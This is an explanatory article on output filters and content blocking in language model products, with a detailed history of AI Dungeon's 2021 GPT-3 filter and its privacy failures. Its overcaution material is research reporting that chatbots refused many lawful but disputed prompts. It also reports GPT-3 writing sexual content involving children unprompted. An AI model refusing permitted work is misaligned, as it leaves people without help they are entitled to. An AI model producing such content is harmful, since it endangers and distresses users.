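# Output filtering and content censorship in commercial language model products, with the case of GPT-3 in AI Dungeon

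## What is an output filter?

An output filter is a program that checks text generated by a language model for content the company offering the product does not allow. It can block the text, replace it, or remove it after the reader has begun to see it. The filter is separate from the language model, which is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. An input filter does the same check on what the user typed, before the model continues it.

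Companies that sell access to language models now routinely run both kinds of filter, and users mostly notice them when a story stops in the middle or a notice replaces an answer. Filters can damage a product. In April 2021 the makers of AI Dungeon, a text game built on OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced one in a hurry and lost the trust of many players.

### The path of a message

Suppose someone asks a storytelling app for a ghost story. The app usually puts a hidden prompt before the request, with standing instructions such as "keep it short" or "write for teenagers", and includes any earlier conversation. It then sends all of this to the company that runs the model.

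The input filter checks the user's request. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if a request to Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, falls in a forbidden category, the app gets an error instead of a story. Anthropic's checks on its Claude Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text that the user never typed can therefore set off a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains.

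If the request passes, the model writes a reply and the output filter checks it. What the user sees depends on whether the app waits for the whole reply or streams it, showing words as the model produces them. When the app waits, Microsoft's service normally withholds a forbidden reply entirely and returns a label naming the content filter as the reason. When the app streams, the ghost story appears on the screen as the model writes it and stops if the filter finds forbidden content.

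OpenAI offers developers a looser arrangement. The model "still generates normally", and the app receives the text together with scores for both the request and the reply. The developer has to use the scores to decide what to show. If the reply is streamed, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, when the user may already have read the whole reply.

The user may therefore see the whole story, half of it or a notice. The story may also come from a different model, since Anthropic's apps can send a blocked request to a less capable one and label the answer as coming from that model. When Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error note that the developer must know to look for.

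### Why models write what nobody asked for

A language model trained on text from the web also learns from the insults and pornography in it. The model continues a passage in whatever way its training makes likely. Because even innocent openings are sometimes followed by offensive text online, the model can produce such text when the user hasn't asked for it.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five models, including GPT-3, continue the first halves. Each model made 25 attempts per prompt, of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A commercial scoring program then rated every continuation for toxicity, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation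 in 25 attempts for about half of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. Some of the harmless openings that led every model to produce toxic text ended on an opening quotation mark, so the continuation had to begin as quoted speech.

Even with no prompt, each of the five models could be expected to produce something toxic within 100 attempts. Gehman and colleagues then scored the web text used to train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and found a significant amount of offensive material in it. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company at first saw GPT-3 as an internal research artifact and filtered toxic text out of the model's training data less aggressively than it might have.

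These figures describe raw models from 2020 and count the worst of 25 attempts. A program judged the attempts, and it agreed with the researchers' verdicts on 80% of a sample of machine-written text. A typical reply was much milder, but a company that answers millions of requests a day has to care about the worst ones.

### Four ways to restrict a model

A company can clean the text a model learns from, train the model to refuse some requests, give it instructions in a hidden prompt, or filter what it writes. Most large products combine several of these.

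Cleaning the training data is the earliest step and is often light. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that drop certain web addresses or explicit profanity, which remove only a little harmful text. Some developers do more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of sexual material and personal data from the whole training collection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) attributes the difficulty of thorough cleaning mainly to the size of the collections and the number of languages in them.

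*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats from training data produced models that lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to tamper with afterwards. It also discusses earlier experiments in which removing toxic text had much worse results. After safety training, models that had learned from the cleaned data were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen the toxic text. One guess is that a model has to know what abuse looks like to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that cleaning works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. This is discouraging for anyone who runs a story app, because cruelty in a novel and cruelty in a threat use much the same words, so cleaning can't remove the threats without also removing the fiction.

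Training a model to refuse changes how it behaves. The makers of Beam, for example, trained a separate copy of their model on examples of the principles it should follow, then used that copy as one of two teachers for the finished model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, acknowledges that no training process can cover every unusual case that comes up in real use.

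A hidden prompt is the quickest of the four to set up, since a developer can write one in an afternoon. The model has learned to give weight to the instructions in a hidden prompt, but because they are only text, nothing forces the model to obey them. Microsoft sells a tool that detects user messages designed to make a model break its instructions.

Unlike the other three, an output filter checks the words the model actually produced. It also works independently, so it can catch a failure of training or of the prompt, and a company can change it without changing the model. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the filter that guards biology questions on its Fable 5 model and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests then went to a weaker model in the company's tests. OpenAI calls stacking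 such layers "defense in depth" and says the reason for it is that every stage has limits.

A crude filter achieves very little. Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of profanities and slurs, but the chance of at least one toxic continuation from a harmless opening fell only from 48% to 43%. This is because text can be toxic without using those words. Further training on non-toxic text brought the chance down to 23%. Commercial filters have since moved well beyond word lists.

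### A refusal and a block

In the campfire story example, the model might reply that a ghost story might frighten younger listeners and offer a tale about a lost lantern instead. This is a refusal, which the model produces itself because of how its makers trained it. In a block, the model writes the ghost story, but a separate program, the output filter, gives the line about the drowned sailor a high score for violence, and the app shows a notice that the content is not supported instead of the story.

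A refusal by the model and a block by the filter can feel the same to the user. A company fixes needless refusals by retraining the model or choosing another one, and needless blocks by adjusting the filter, which is usually quicker.

In *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, AI Dungeon's developer, Latitude, explains to players that a popup saying the story content is not supported comes from the company's filter, while a line in the story such as "I'm sorry, but I can't continue" comes from the model. Latitude calls the apology a hallucination and blames "censored training data". Safety training seems a likelier source, since it teaches models to apologise in those words.

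The industry's terminology blurs the distinction between filtering and a model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* uses "refusal" for a filter cutting off a reply, an error when a request fails validation, and the model declining in ordinary text. Researchers who study models from outside classify refusals by what they can observe. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates "error refusals", where the service returns an error instead of an answer, from "canned refusals", where the same stock sentence recurs. OpenAI warns developers that a model's refusal may itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the model is refusing to help with.

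### Provider, developer, user

Three parties have a stake in what the filter does. The provider runs the language model and sells access to it, as OpenAI does. The developer builds a product on that model, as Latitude did with AI Dungeon, and the user types into the product. One company can be both provider and developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but in the story app they are separate and may want different things. The provider worries about its reputation and about the law in many countries. The developer wants horror stories frightening enough to sell. The user, who may be a novelist or a fourteen-year-old, wants the story to continue.

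Providers have settled whose instructions take precedence, at least for the model's own behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to put its own hard rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Either the developer or the user may change a larger set of defaults. Anthropic calls the provider, developer and user the "principals" its model serves, and refers to developers as "operators".

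Filters follow a similar pattern. Microsoft lets every customer choose how severe a text must be before the filter acts, but customers need its approval to turn the filters off. Latitude lets players choose between Safe, Moderate and Mature settings, but its filter for sexual content involving minors can still be triggered on Mature, the most permissive setting. A single paragraph of fiction may therefore have to satisfy rules from all three parties, and a user whose story is stopped can't easily tell whose rule it broke.

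### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most filters rely on a classifier, a program that gives a text a score or label for each kind of forbidden content. OpenAI's classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category, such as harassment or graphic violence. A score of 0.7 for violence expresses the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in that category, not how violent the text is. Microsoft's main classifiers instead sort text into four levels of severity.

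Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Any threshold will produce both false positives, where the filter flags permitted text, and false negatives, where it lets forbidden text through. The company's own policy defines what is permitted or forbidden, and it may be stricter than the law or the user's taste.

Imagine that the story app forbids graphic violence and that its classifier has scored five passages.

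| Passage | Company policy | Score | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picnic by a lake | permitted | 0.02 | passes | passes |
| A surgeon stitches a cut hand | permitted | 0.55 | flagged: false positive | passes |
| A knight kills a dragon | permitted | 0.70 | flagged: false positive | passes |
| An execution in cool, clinical detail | forbidden | 0.60 | flagged | passes: false negative |
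| A battle, wound by wound | forbidden | 0.95 | flagged | flagged |

At 0.5 the filter catches both forbidden passages and spoils two harmless ones. At 0.8 the surgeon and the knight go free, and so does the execution. No threshold gets all five right, because the classifier has scored the dragon above the execution. Moving the line only exchanges one error for the other; to have fewer of both, the company needs a classifier that puts the passages in a better order. (Precision and recall, the usual measures of accuracy, track the two errors separately: false positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall.)

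Companies make this trade-off knowingly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that a false negative in this area could help someone build a weapon, while a false positive would only annoy a student. It still keeps what it calls a safety margin, blocking some requests that are very probably harmless. When it tightened its cybersecurity filter, it said the new version would flag innocent coding and debugging work more often. Thresholds also become outdated. OpenAI tells developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores as it upgrades the classifier.

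How much harm a false positive does depends on the user. A biology student gets an answer from a weaker model, but someone three weeks into a long piece of fiction may lose the story.

### "Moderation" and "censorship"

When a filter removes people's text, they often call it censorship, while companies prefer "moderation" or "safety". The dispute predates language models. *The Word Censorship Has An Actual Meaning* (Moses, 2024) describes both sides of it on social media. Elon Musk says moderation is "a propaganda word for censorship". On the other side, Dave Willner, who had worked on trust and safety at Facebook and OpenAI, answered a question on the subject by pointing out that Mark Zuckerberg "does not own any prisons".

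Moses, a lawyer and former content moderator, agrees with Willner and would reserve the word "censorship" for states. He argues that governments silence dissent and can use force to do so, whereas platforms remove harmful posts so that more people can take part, and anyone they ban can go elsewhere. He grants that censorship is a moral idea as well as a legal one, and that the term can apply to any group with the power to decide how another group may express itself.

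His argument only partly applies to language models. A filter in a story app often acts on a private draft, with no audience to protect and no other people to drive away. Switching apps is also harder if the rivals run on the same provider's model. However, the filter blocks text that the model generated, and the user can still write the scene by hand.

Critics of the companies use "censorship" for any blocking of lawful text. Researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, wrote in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (2024) that chatbots "often censor output" on matters the companies consider controversial. Chatbots had refused more than 40% of the think tank's 268 prompts on lawful but disputed subjects. When the think tank repeated the tests, the rate had dropped to about 25%, according to an account published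 by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. Some academics use "censorship" as a neutral technical term. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* classes an outright refusal as "hard censorship" and the silent omission of important facts as "soft censorship". Participants in a discussion recorded in the Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* objected to "moderation" as a euphemism.

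"Blocking" is a more useful word for the act than "censorship" because it leaves open whether the act was justified. "Censorship" is best used only when reporting the views of people who call it that, along with their reasons.

Reserving the word "censorship" for states has also become harder in practice. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, July 2026) reported research by the Meta-funded Oversight Board, which found that leading models were twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments as other governments. As the headline of ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) suggests, a private company's product may extend a state's restrictions to users whom that state does not govern.

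## What happened when AI Dungeon began filtering GPT-3?

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model plays the dungeon master, the narrator of a Dungeons & Dragons game. The player types an action, such as offering a pastry to a dragon, and the model writes what happens next. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version at a programming contest in spring 2019.

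### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The first version of AI Dungeon ran on GPT-2, gave players a menu of actions and often wrote nonsense. A few thousand people tried it, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*. In November 2019 OpenAI released a much larger GPT-2, which it had held back for months partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce abusive text. Walton trained this model further on stories scraped from a website for amateur gamebooks and replaced the menu with a box where players could type anything.

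The new version came out in December 2019 and drew 100,000 players in a week. Downloads of the model cost $50,000 in three days, and Walton had to take the game offline until fans helped him find a cheaper way to share it. By February 2020 the game had more than a million players. Walton and his brother Alan founded Latitude to turn it into a business with paid subscriptions.

The game kept no record of who was in the room or what the hero was carrying. The model received the last eight exchanges of the story, plus any facts the player had pinned, and predicted a continuation. Players could edit a reply, undo it or ask for another, and publish their adventures for others to read. An adventure therefore mixed the player's lines with the model's, and each new reply depended on both, which made it hard to assign blame for where a story went.

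In mid-2020 Latitude moved AI Dungeon to GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers set during training) as the largest GPT-2. Subscribers got the full model under the name Dragon, and its stories were far more coherent. Fans could download GPT-2 and run the game on their own computers, but Latitude used GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial service, so OpenAI could monitor the text and cut off the game's access to the model.

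OpenAI had its own content filters by then. WIRED reported that OpenAI required most of its customers to use them, but not Latitude.

Latitude offered a "safe mode", which was on by default and kept the model's text fit for a family audience. Players could turn it off. When a reporter for Utah Business, a regional magazine, did so, a first adventure about a princess rescuing her kingdom soon became pornographic. Walton told the magazine in February 2021 that he hadn't expected this side of the game. He explained that the developer of a traditional game has to program every possibility, whereas with AI everything is possible from the start and the developer has to add constraints. He was more interested in helping players avoid what they didn't want to see than in trying to "clamp down on things".

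That policy treated unwanted content as a matter of the player's taste and did not cover content that the provider would reject regardless of what the player wanted.

### OpenAI's demand

Soon after the move to GPT-3, before anyone demanded a filter, Walton noticed that the game had begun to produce sexual situations involving children, according to the technology news site TechSpot. Some players were trying to get such stories, but others, quoted by the entertainment site Screen Rant (2021), described innocent scenes with child characters turning sexual although they had typed nothing to suggest it.

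Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes a report by WIRED's Tom Simonite that a new monitoring system showed some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories about children. In spring 2021, OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told WIRED that moderation decisions were "difficult in some cases, but not this one" and that "this is not the future for AI that any of us want".

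Latitude's own account, *OpenAI and Filters*, dates from about two years later and differs on how the matter began. In this version, Latitude learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and Latitude was the one to raise safety with OpenAI.

Both companies may have found evidence separately. Anyone could read the published stories, while OpenAI could examine the text passing through its model, including private stories. The accounts still conflict over which company approached the other. WIRED's appeared in early May 2021 and included a statement from OpenAI, which would want its monitoring to look effective. Latitude wrote its account after changing providers and had an equally good reason to show itself acting first. WIRED's account is slightly more credible because it was published while memories were fresh, but neither account rules out the other.

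The sources also disagree about whether OpenAI's rules already prohibited the material. Utah Business reported that OpenAI had complained of content that violated its terms of service. Latitude wrote that OpenAI "chose to change their content policy" to prohibit the material, a change Latitude agreed with. OpenAI (2021) stated in November of that year that it had always prohibited uses contrary to the principles in its charter, the company's founding statement of purpose. A rule that broad could cover the material without naming it, so OpenAI may have seen the change as a clarification, while Latitude saw it as a new rule.

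Only Latitude has described the terms in detail. OpenAI let Latitude either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's. Latitude considered OpenAI's filters useless for an adventure game because they also blocked sex and fantasy violence, so it built its own. "The risk of getting shut down was real," Latitude wrote. The company had little bargaining power because it had about 20 employees and only one supplier of language models.

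The deadline explains why the filter was crude. It is a weaker excuse for not warning players, since a short blog post would have been enough.

### An unannounced test

Latitude switched on the filter, which it called a "test system", in late April. Players knew nothing about it until some of their stories stopped and the game showed the error "The AI doesn't know what to say." They began to speculate about censorship and about who was reading their stories. By comparing notes, they worked out that the test affected sexual stories depicting minors or bestiality. The next day Latitude published a blog post that mentioned only sexual content depicting minors as the target.

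The filter probably launched on April 26, 2021, though sources differ by a day. Utah Business gives that date and quotes a complaint that a player posted the same day. ActuIA, a French news site about AI, reports that Latitude's blog post came out on a Tuesday and opened with "Yesterday, we released a test system", which also points to Monday, April 26. The April 27 date comes from a security researcher's report that appeared the same week and was republished as Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021).

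In the post, Latitude admitted that its silence had surprised players and volunteer moderators. It banned sexual content involving minors, including in fantasy settings, and promised to keep allowing consensual adult sex, violence and profanity. In a passage that Screen Rant quotes, it restated its founding commitment to "freedom of thought and expression" and then its "zero tolerance" for the banned material.

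The filter was inaccurate and stopped innocent stories, including one that mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". Latitude also let software ban players automatically, and later acknowledged that some of those bans were wrong. It had banned some players for text the model wrote. Players had also found unsafe material in the data Latitude used to fine-tune the model. After removing it, Latitude concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from such material too.

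### Who could read a private story

Players were angrier about privacy than about content being flagged by mistake. In the blog post, Latitude wrote that it "reviews content flagged by the model" to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. This applied to private stories as well as published ones.

Latitude then explained the rule more fully on Discord, a chat service many players used. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported on April 30 that a moderator would stop reading a story if they found that the filter had flagged it by mistake. If the flag looked correct, the moderator "may look at the user's other stories" for further signs of forbidden use.

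Even under this rule, a moderator had to read some of the story to tell that a flag was mistaken, so each mistaken flag that reached a moderator exposed private text that broke no rules. One correct flag could let moderators read everything else the player had written, including stories that the filter had already let through.

Walton told Vice that people looked only at the "very few cases" that violated the terms of service, and that a Latitude developer reviewed them to check the automated system's accuracy. This seems to conflict with the rule Latitude had given on Discord, under which staff also read stories that turned out to be innocent. He may have meant that such cases were rare, but Latitude gave no figures.

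He also conceded that specific flags players had complained about were errors, and said Latitude was working on a way for players to report such errors. He told Vice that the company would admit its mistakes and correct them as quickly as it could.

In 2021, Latitude justified human review of private stories by citing its own needs and the law. It later wrote that it had been "required to manually moderate player stories" to remain compliant with OpenAI. If so, OpenAI was at least partly responsible for the practice that players argued with Latitude about that spring. OpenAI's public remarks at the time addressed the forbidden material, but not who should read private stories to find it.

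### The players' revolt

The game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. Memes attacking Latitude filled the game's Reddit forum, and the moderators of an unofficial Discord server shut it down temporarily so they could sleep. Utah Business, which reported all this, noted that players were deliberately driving the ratings down. The score is therefore better evidence of how angry and organised those players were than of how many of the game's million players agreed with them.

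In April 2021 no other company offered a comparable game, so players could not easily switch, as the lawyer Moses argued people banned from a social media platform can. A group calling itself NovelAI set out to build an alternative on GPT-Neo, a freely available model that OpenAI did not control. The group's Discord server grew from zero to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before there was even an early test version to try.

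Few of the players quoted in the press defended the material Latitude was trying to block, and those who spoke to Vice accepted that the company had to moderate. Altman defended the ban as an easy decision, but that didn't address most of their complaints, which were about having their private stories read and about a filter that confused mentions of laptops with mentions of children.

One objection to the ban itself was that it might expand. On the day the test began, a player wrote on Discord that a ban on underage content might be "perfectly acceptable to almost everyone", but that such censorship had a "creeping nature". The player questioned why anyone would put months into a product if the company would keep forbidding more.

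Players who expected the rules to tighten were proved partly right within seven months. In November 2021 OpenAI barred content meant to arouse sexual excitement from its service, except for sex education and wellness. It said that its system could not "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use" and that it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as its filters improved. Many players had blamed Latitude for the tightening they expected, but the new restriction came from OpenAI, and Latitude had promised to keep supporting adult content.

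A second group of players objected because they used the game for something closer to therapy. One man, who asked Vice for anonymity, had used it to explore sexual fantasies involving domination that his wife did not share, without being unfaithful to her. He called the review of his stories an outrage because a "broken algorithm" reacting to unconnected words could trigger it.

Another player, known as CabbieCat, was using the game to deal with experiences of child sexual assault. CabbieCat valued being able to pause or edit a scene at any moment and called this "an excellent therapeutic tool". The filter targeted the very subject someone in that position needed to write about, and a flag could let a stranger read something like a diary. To CabbieCat, the change felt more like "revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along" than like protection for victims.

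Two people's accounts can't show how common such uses were or whether they helped, but the accounts do reveal a kind of harm that a filter's error rate doesn't measure. Even if the filter classified CabbieCat's story correctly under Latitude's rules, having someone else read the story could still hurt CabbieCat.

Other players asked why the model still produced the forbidden material. One listed this on Twitter alongside the privacy violations, the broken filter and the lack of openness, then asked how any of it would protect a real person. The complaint had some merit, because players could not change what the model had learned from its training data.

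Outside the community, opinion was less hostile. Screen Rant thought the safeguards were necessary and reported that they seemed to mostly work, with wrongly flagged stories apparently the exception. Vice found a "plethora" of obviously wrong flags on Reddit, as well as screenshots of text the filter should have stopped but hadn't. Neither outlet could tell how often the filter was wrong. Players post the failures and have no reason to post the thousands of stories that pass, while a reviewer trying the game for an afternoon sees only a few stories.

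Walton described the conflict to Vice as a "tension between user freedom and community safety" that every technology company faced. This was true, but it didn't answer players who wanted to know who had read their stories. Three weeks after the launch, Utah Business wrote that Latitude had done nothing to address players' concerns and had been silent since its first post. This slightly overstates the silence, since Latitude had explained its rule on Discord and Walton had answered Vice, but the company still communicated very little during the revolt.

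### What the security researcher found

A few days into the dispute over privacy, players learned that strangers could also have read their stories. A security researcher published a report on a flaw in the system that the game's website and apps used to fetch data. Stories were numbered in sequence, and a request meant for voting on a story could return its full text, even if the story was private. The researcher could go through the numbers in order, making about 1,000 requests a minute. Stories dating back to December 2019 were at risk.

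The researcher found the flaw on April 18, collected data for a few hours, told Latitude on April 19 and published only after Latitude had fixed it. According to the researcher, Latitude had fixed the same flaw after an earlier report and then let it return, so the researcher used publicity as "leverage" to make the company take security more seriously.

According to Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability*, the company fixed the flaw promptly and, as far as it knows, nobody else exploited it. Latitude admits that it took too long to tell players because it wanted its findings to be complete. Gizmodo Australia reports that Latitude also began an audit of its whole system and commissioned an outside assessment. Latitude dates the researcher's access to April 15 to 19, but the report describes a few hours on April 18 and 19 spent collecting stories that players had created since April 15. Latitude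 may have mistaken the dates of the stories for the dates of the intrusion.

Before deleting the stories, the researcher used them to find out what players were writing. The sample began with all 343,000 adventures created from April 15 through April 18, 2021. The researcher removed everything the model had written, to count only words typed by players. The researcher also removed multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening prompts that many players shared, and any adventures beyond a player's fifth. This left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million player actions.

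A program then searched the players' text. If it found a word that people use only in a sexual sense, it marked the adventure as both explicit and "not safe for work". If it found a word that was unsuitable for work but could have another meaning, it applied only the second label. It marked 31.4% of the adventures as explicit and 46.3% as not safe for work, including the explicit ones.

The researcher called both figures lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete, and an adventure full of unlisted words would count as clean. The figures also miss some sexual stories because they leave out the model's text. A player could type only "open the door" and "go on" while the model wrote the pornography.

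But "lower bound" is too strong for the larger figure, because words with more than one meaning can appear in innocent stories and inflate the count. The researcher describes spot checks on the word counts, but no comparison of the labels with a person's reading of whole stories. The 31.4% figure is more reliable because it is based on words with no innocent use.

A single word was enough to label an adventure, so the figures don't distinguish stories centered on sex from those with a passing joke about it. They also count adventures rather than people, though the researcher mistakenly wrote that "almost half of the userbase" was involved. Vice opened its report by saying that about half of the game's content was porn, but the share the researcher called explicit was closer to a third.

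The most useful figure for judging Latitude's filter would have been the base rate, the share of stories that actually contained the forbidden material. The analysis didn't measure it. Its 31.4% figure covers sexual writing of every kind, most of which Latitude may well have permitted, so it doesn't show whether the forbidden material appeared in one story in fifty or one in fifty thousand.

It is much better evidence about privacy. Even if the true share of sexual stories was somewhat lower, tens of thousands of adventures from just four days contained text that their authors would hate to see made public. The researcher compared the danger to someone hacking an adult website and blackmailing its users. The researcher also admitted that it was ironic to lecture Latitude about moderation as a breach of trust after reading private stories in bulk to make this point.

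### The Taskup leak

On May 27, 2021, Latitude learned that about 100 excerpts from players' stories had appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The company traced the excerpts to Taskup, a firm it had never employed, and asked OpenAI whether it knew the name. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* gives the fullest account.

OpenAI investigated and told Latitude that the firm OpenAI paid to label data was using Taskup. One Taskup contractor had been labelling stories to help OpenAI identify written sexual content involving children, and had posted parts of them to 4chan. People have to label examples like these before a company can train or test a classifier. Some of the examples came from AI Dungeon, and Latitude wrote that OpenAI had shared them "without our knowledge or permission". OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the labelling firm.

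A private story could pass from the player to Latitude, then to OpenAI, OpenAI's labelling firm, Taskup and a single contractor. In April, Latitude had told players about review by its own staff. If its later account is right, it could not have warned them about the contractor, because it did not know anyone outside OpenAI was reading the text.

The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, but that information never became public. Latitude asks players for no personal details except an email address. It suspects that the player had typed real names and places into a story, where they would have remained even if account names were removed from the sample.

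Latitude again took too long to tell players. It says this was partly because its lawyers advised it to say nothing until it had finished reporting the leak to European data protection authorities, advice it now calls a mistake. It also says OpenAI had to approve all its communications at the time and was slow to do so. The same requirement might help explain why Latitude said so little in the weeks after the filter's launch, although Latitude mentions it only in connection with the leak.

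All of this is Latitude's version, written after August 2022, when OpenAI was no longer its main supplier. It suits Latitude to place the leak several steps away from the company, but Latitude also admits unflattering facts, such as the late disclosure, which makes the rest somewhat easier to believe. The security flaw and the Taskup leak were separate events, though players often remember them as one. The researcher published only totals for words and phrases, while the contractor posted pieces of actual stories.

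### The end of human review

Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. It wrote that players had told it "loud and clear" that the practice invaded their privacy, and that it had come to agree. That month it also announced a new arrangement with OpenAI, under which a request that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models and the game would continue.

Latitude later replaced OpenAI as its main provider and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depended on a single provider. It gives no date for the change. It has also parted with the employees and consultants whose advice led to decisions it now regrets. In its apology, Latitude blames others for some of what happened, which it describes as outside its control, but accepts responsibility for choosing its partners.

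Latitude's current rule on private stories is nearly the opposite of the one it announced on Discord. The company tells players that it does not moderate unpublished single-player stories or close accounts over them, and that no person reviews the case when the model reaches a limit on what it may write.

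## Why did the AI Dungeon filter misfire, and what replaced it?

Latitude never published the code of its April 2021 filter, so any explanation of its mistakes is inference. Techdirt calls the filter a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases, and mentions "keyword searches" of private stories. Latitude calls it "a simple filter solution" that was "poorly executed". The mistakes players reported are more informative than these short descriptions, and most are what one would expect from a program that looks for a sign of a child near a suggestive word.

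### What the wrong flags had in common

The best-known wrong flag came from a sentence that TechSpot (2021) gives as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Imagine a rule with two lists. One holds signs of a child, such as "boy", "kids" or any age under 18, and the other holds words that often occur in sexual writing. The filter blocks any passage that contains an entry from both. Applied to the laptop, the rule works like this:

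1. It finds "8-year-old" and counts a child, because it doesn't check which noun the age describes.
2. It finds "turn on", which can mean "arouse", and doesn't check that the thing being turned on is a machine.
3. The two matches are a few words apart, so it blocks the sentence.

The same rule would disrupt a story about a family. A player called Kagamirin02 told Vice that when they played a mother, the filter blocked actions such as hugging the kids goodbye before work and kept the model from mentioning the children at all. Nearly every line of such a story contains a sign of a child, so any affectionate or physical word, such as "hug", can complete the match. The report also suggests that the filter checked both the player's text and the model's, which agrees with Techdirt's description.

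Kagamirin02's other story was about a ballerina who twisted an ankle, and the filter flagged it right after the word "fuck". That word would certainly be on the second list because it has a sexual meaning, although people also say it when they are in pain. It is less clear which word indicated a child. Perhaps "ballerina" was on the first list, or perhaps an earlier line mentioned a girl or an age. If it was an earlier line, the filter was checking more than one sentence at a time, which would make accidental matches more common because the two words could come from unrelated events.

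One example does not fit the two-list rule well. TechSpot quotes a player whose story was stopped at "Did you find that stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy?", which mentions a boy but nothing suggestive. Either the filter matched something suggestive earlier in the story, or it sometimes acted on a sign of a child alone.

Screenshots seen by Vice showed that the filter also let through stories it should have stopped. A word rule misses these stories and blocks laptops because it matches words, while the policy is about what happens in the story. Latitude had already seen this problem with adult content. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that the game's early "safe mode" removed suggestions containing certain words, and that some players thought it improved the erotic writing because the model used analogies and euphemisms instead. In 2020,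 Latitude also tried replacing the word "rape" with "respect" but dropped the idea.

The policy was difficult to turn into a list of words. Latitude's announcement, quoted by Utah Business (2021), covered "sexual or suggestive" content involving minors, including fantasy characters who only appear to be minors. Whether a scene is suggestive, or a character seems young, depends on the rest of the story. Adding words to the list can catch more forbidden scenes, but it also flags more harmless text, such as mentions of laptops.

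The filter may instead have been a trained classifier. In its April post, Latitude wrote that it reviewed content "flagged by the model for the purposes of improving the model", which sounds more like a classifier than a word list. A small classifier trained in a hurry could make the same mistakes. If "year-old" appeared mostly in its examples of forbidden content, it would learn to treat the phrase as a warning sign wherever it occurred. The reported errors don't show which kind of program Latitude used, but in either case it reacted to words without identifying who was doing what to whom.

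Latitude later described a similar problem with a feature that let players ban words. Latitude's *What happened to Banned Words?* explains that the feature made the model less likely to choose certain tokens, which may be only pieces of words. Banning "car" could also suppress "scar" and "cartoon", while "Car" with a capital letter might still get through. Latitude removed the feature, partly because newer models no longer supported it, and now advises players to describe what they want in ordinary language. The April filter used a different mechanism, but it also blocked harmless text and missed text it was meant to block.

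### When the model wrote the forbidden text

The second problem was that the system could treat players as responsible for text the model wrote, which a better word list would not have fixed. According to Utah Business, the model wrote most of the explicit text in the game, even when a player had prompted it. Sometimes it did so unprompted. WIRED describes players who tried to mount a dragon to travel and found the scene turning sexual.

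Within days of the December 2019 launch, Nick Walton acknowledged on Reddit that players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", and said Latitude was working on a filter. In the game's early months, players posted examples of the model writing children into sexual scenes. By April 2021, Latitude therefore had good reason to know that a forbidden passage in a player's story did not prove the player had wanted it.

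Some of the trouble came from fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a general model write in a particular style. Walton (nickwalton00, 2020) said on Twitter that Latitude had fine-tuned the game's version of GPT-3 on "a specific dataset". The company later admitted that it should have screened its fine-tuning data better.

A model can reproduce recognisable details from its fine-tuning data. 50 Years of Text Games reports that writers on ChooseYourStory, the gamebook site from which Walton took stories for the 2019 version, noticed their characters' names appearing suspiciously often in AI Dungeon. Screen Rant reported that some players suspected the human-written training stories were also the source of the sexual scenes. Latitude has confirmed that its data contained unsafe text, but not which stories it came from.

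Latitude removed the text from its own stories and retrained the model, but the forbidden scenes still appeared. It blamed OpenAI's underlying model. This is Latitude's claim, but it is plausible, since GPT-3 learned mostly from web text that Latitude had no way to clean.

A player could then get into trouble for something the model wrote. If the model writes a forbidden sentence and the filter misses it, the sentence becomes part of the story. When the player types something harmless, such as "open the door", the game sends the recent story back to the model along with the new action. If the filter checks the whole request, it may now find the forbidden sentence in text arriving from the player's account.

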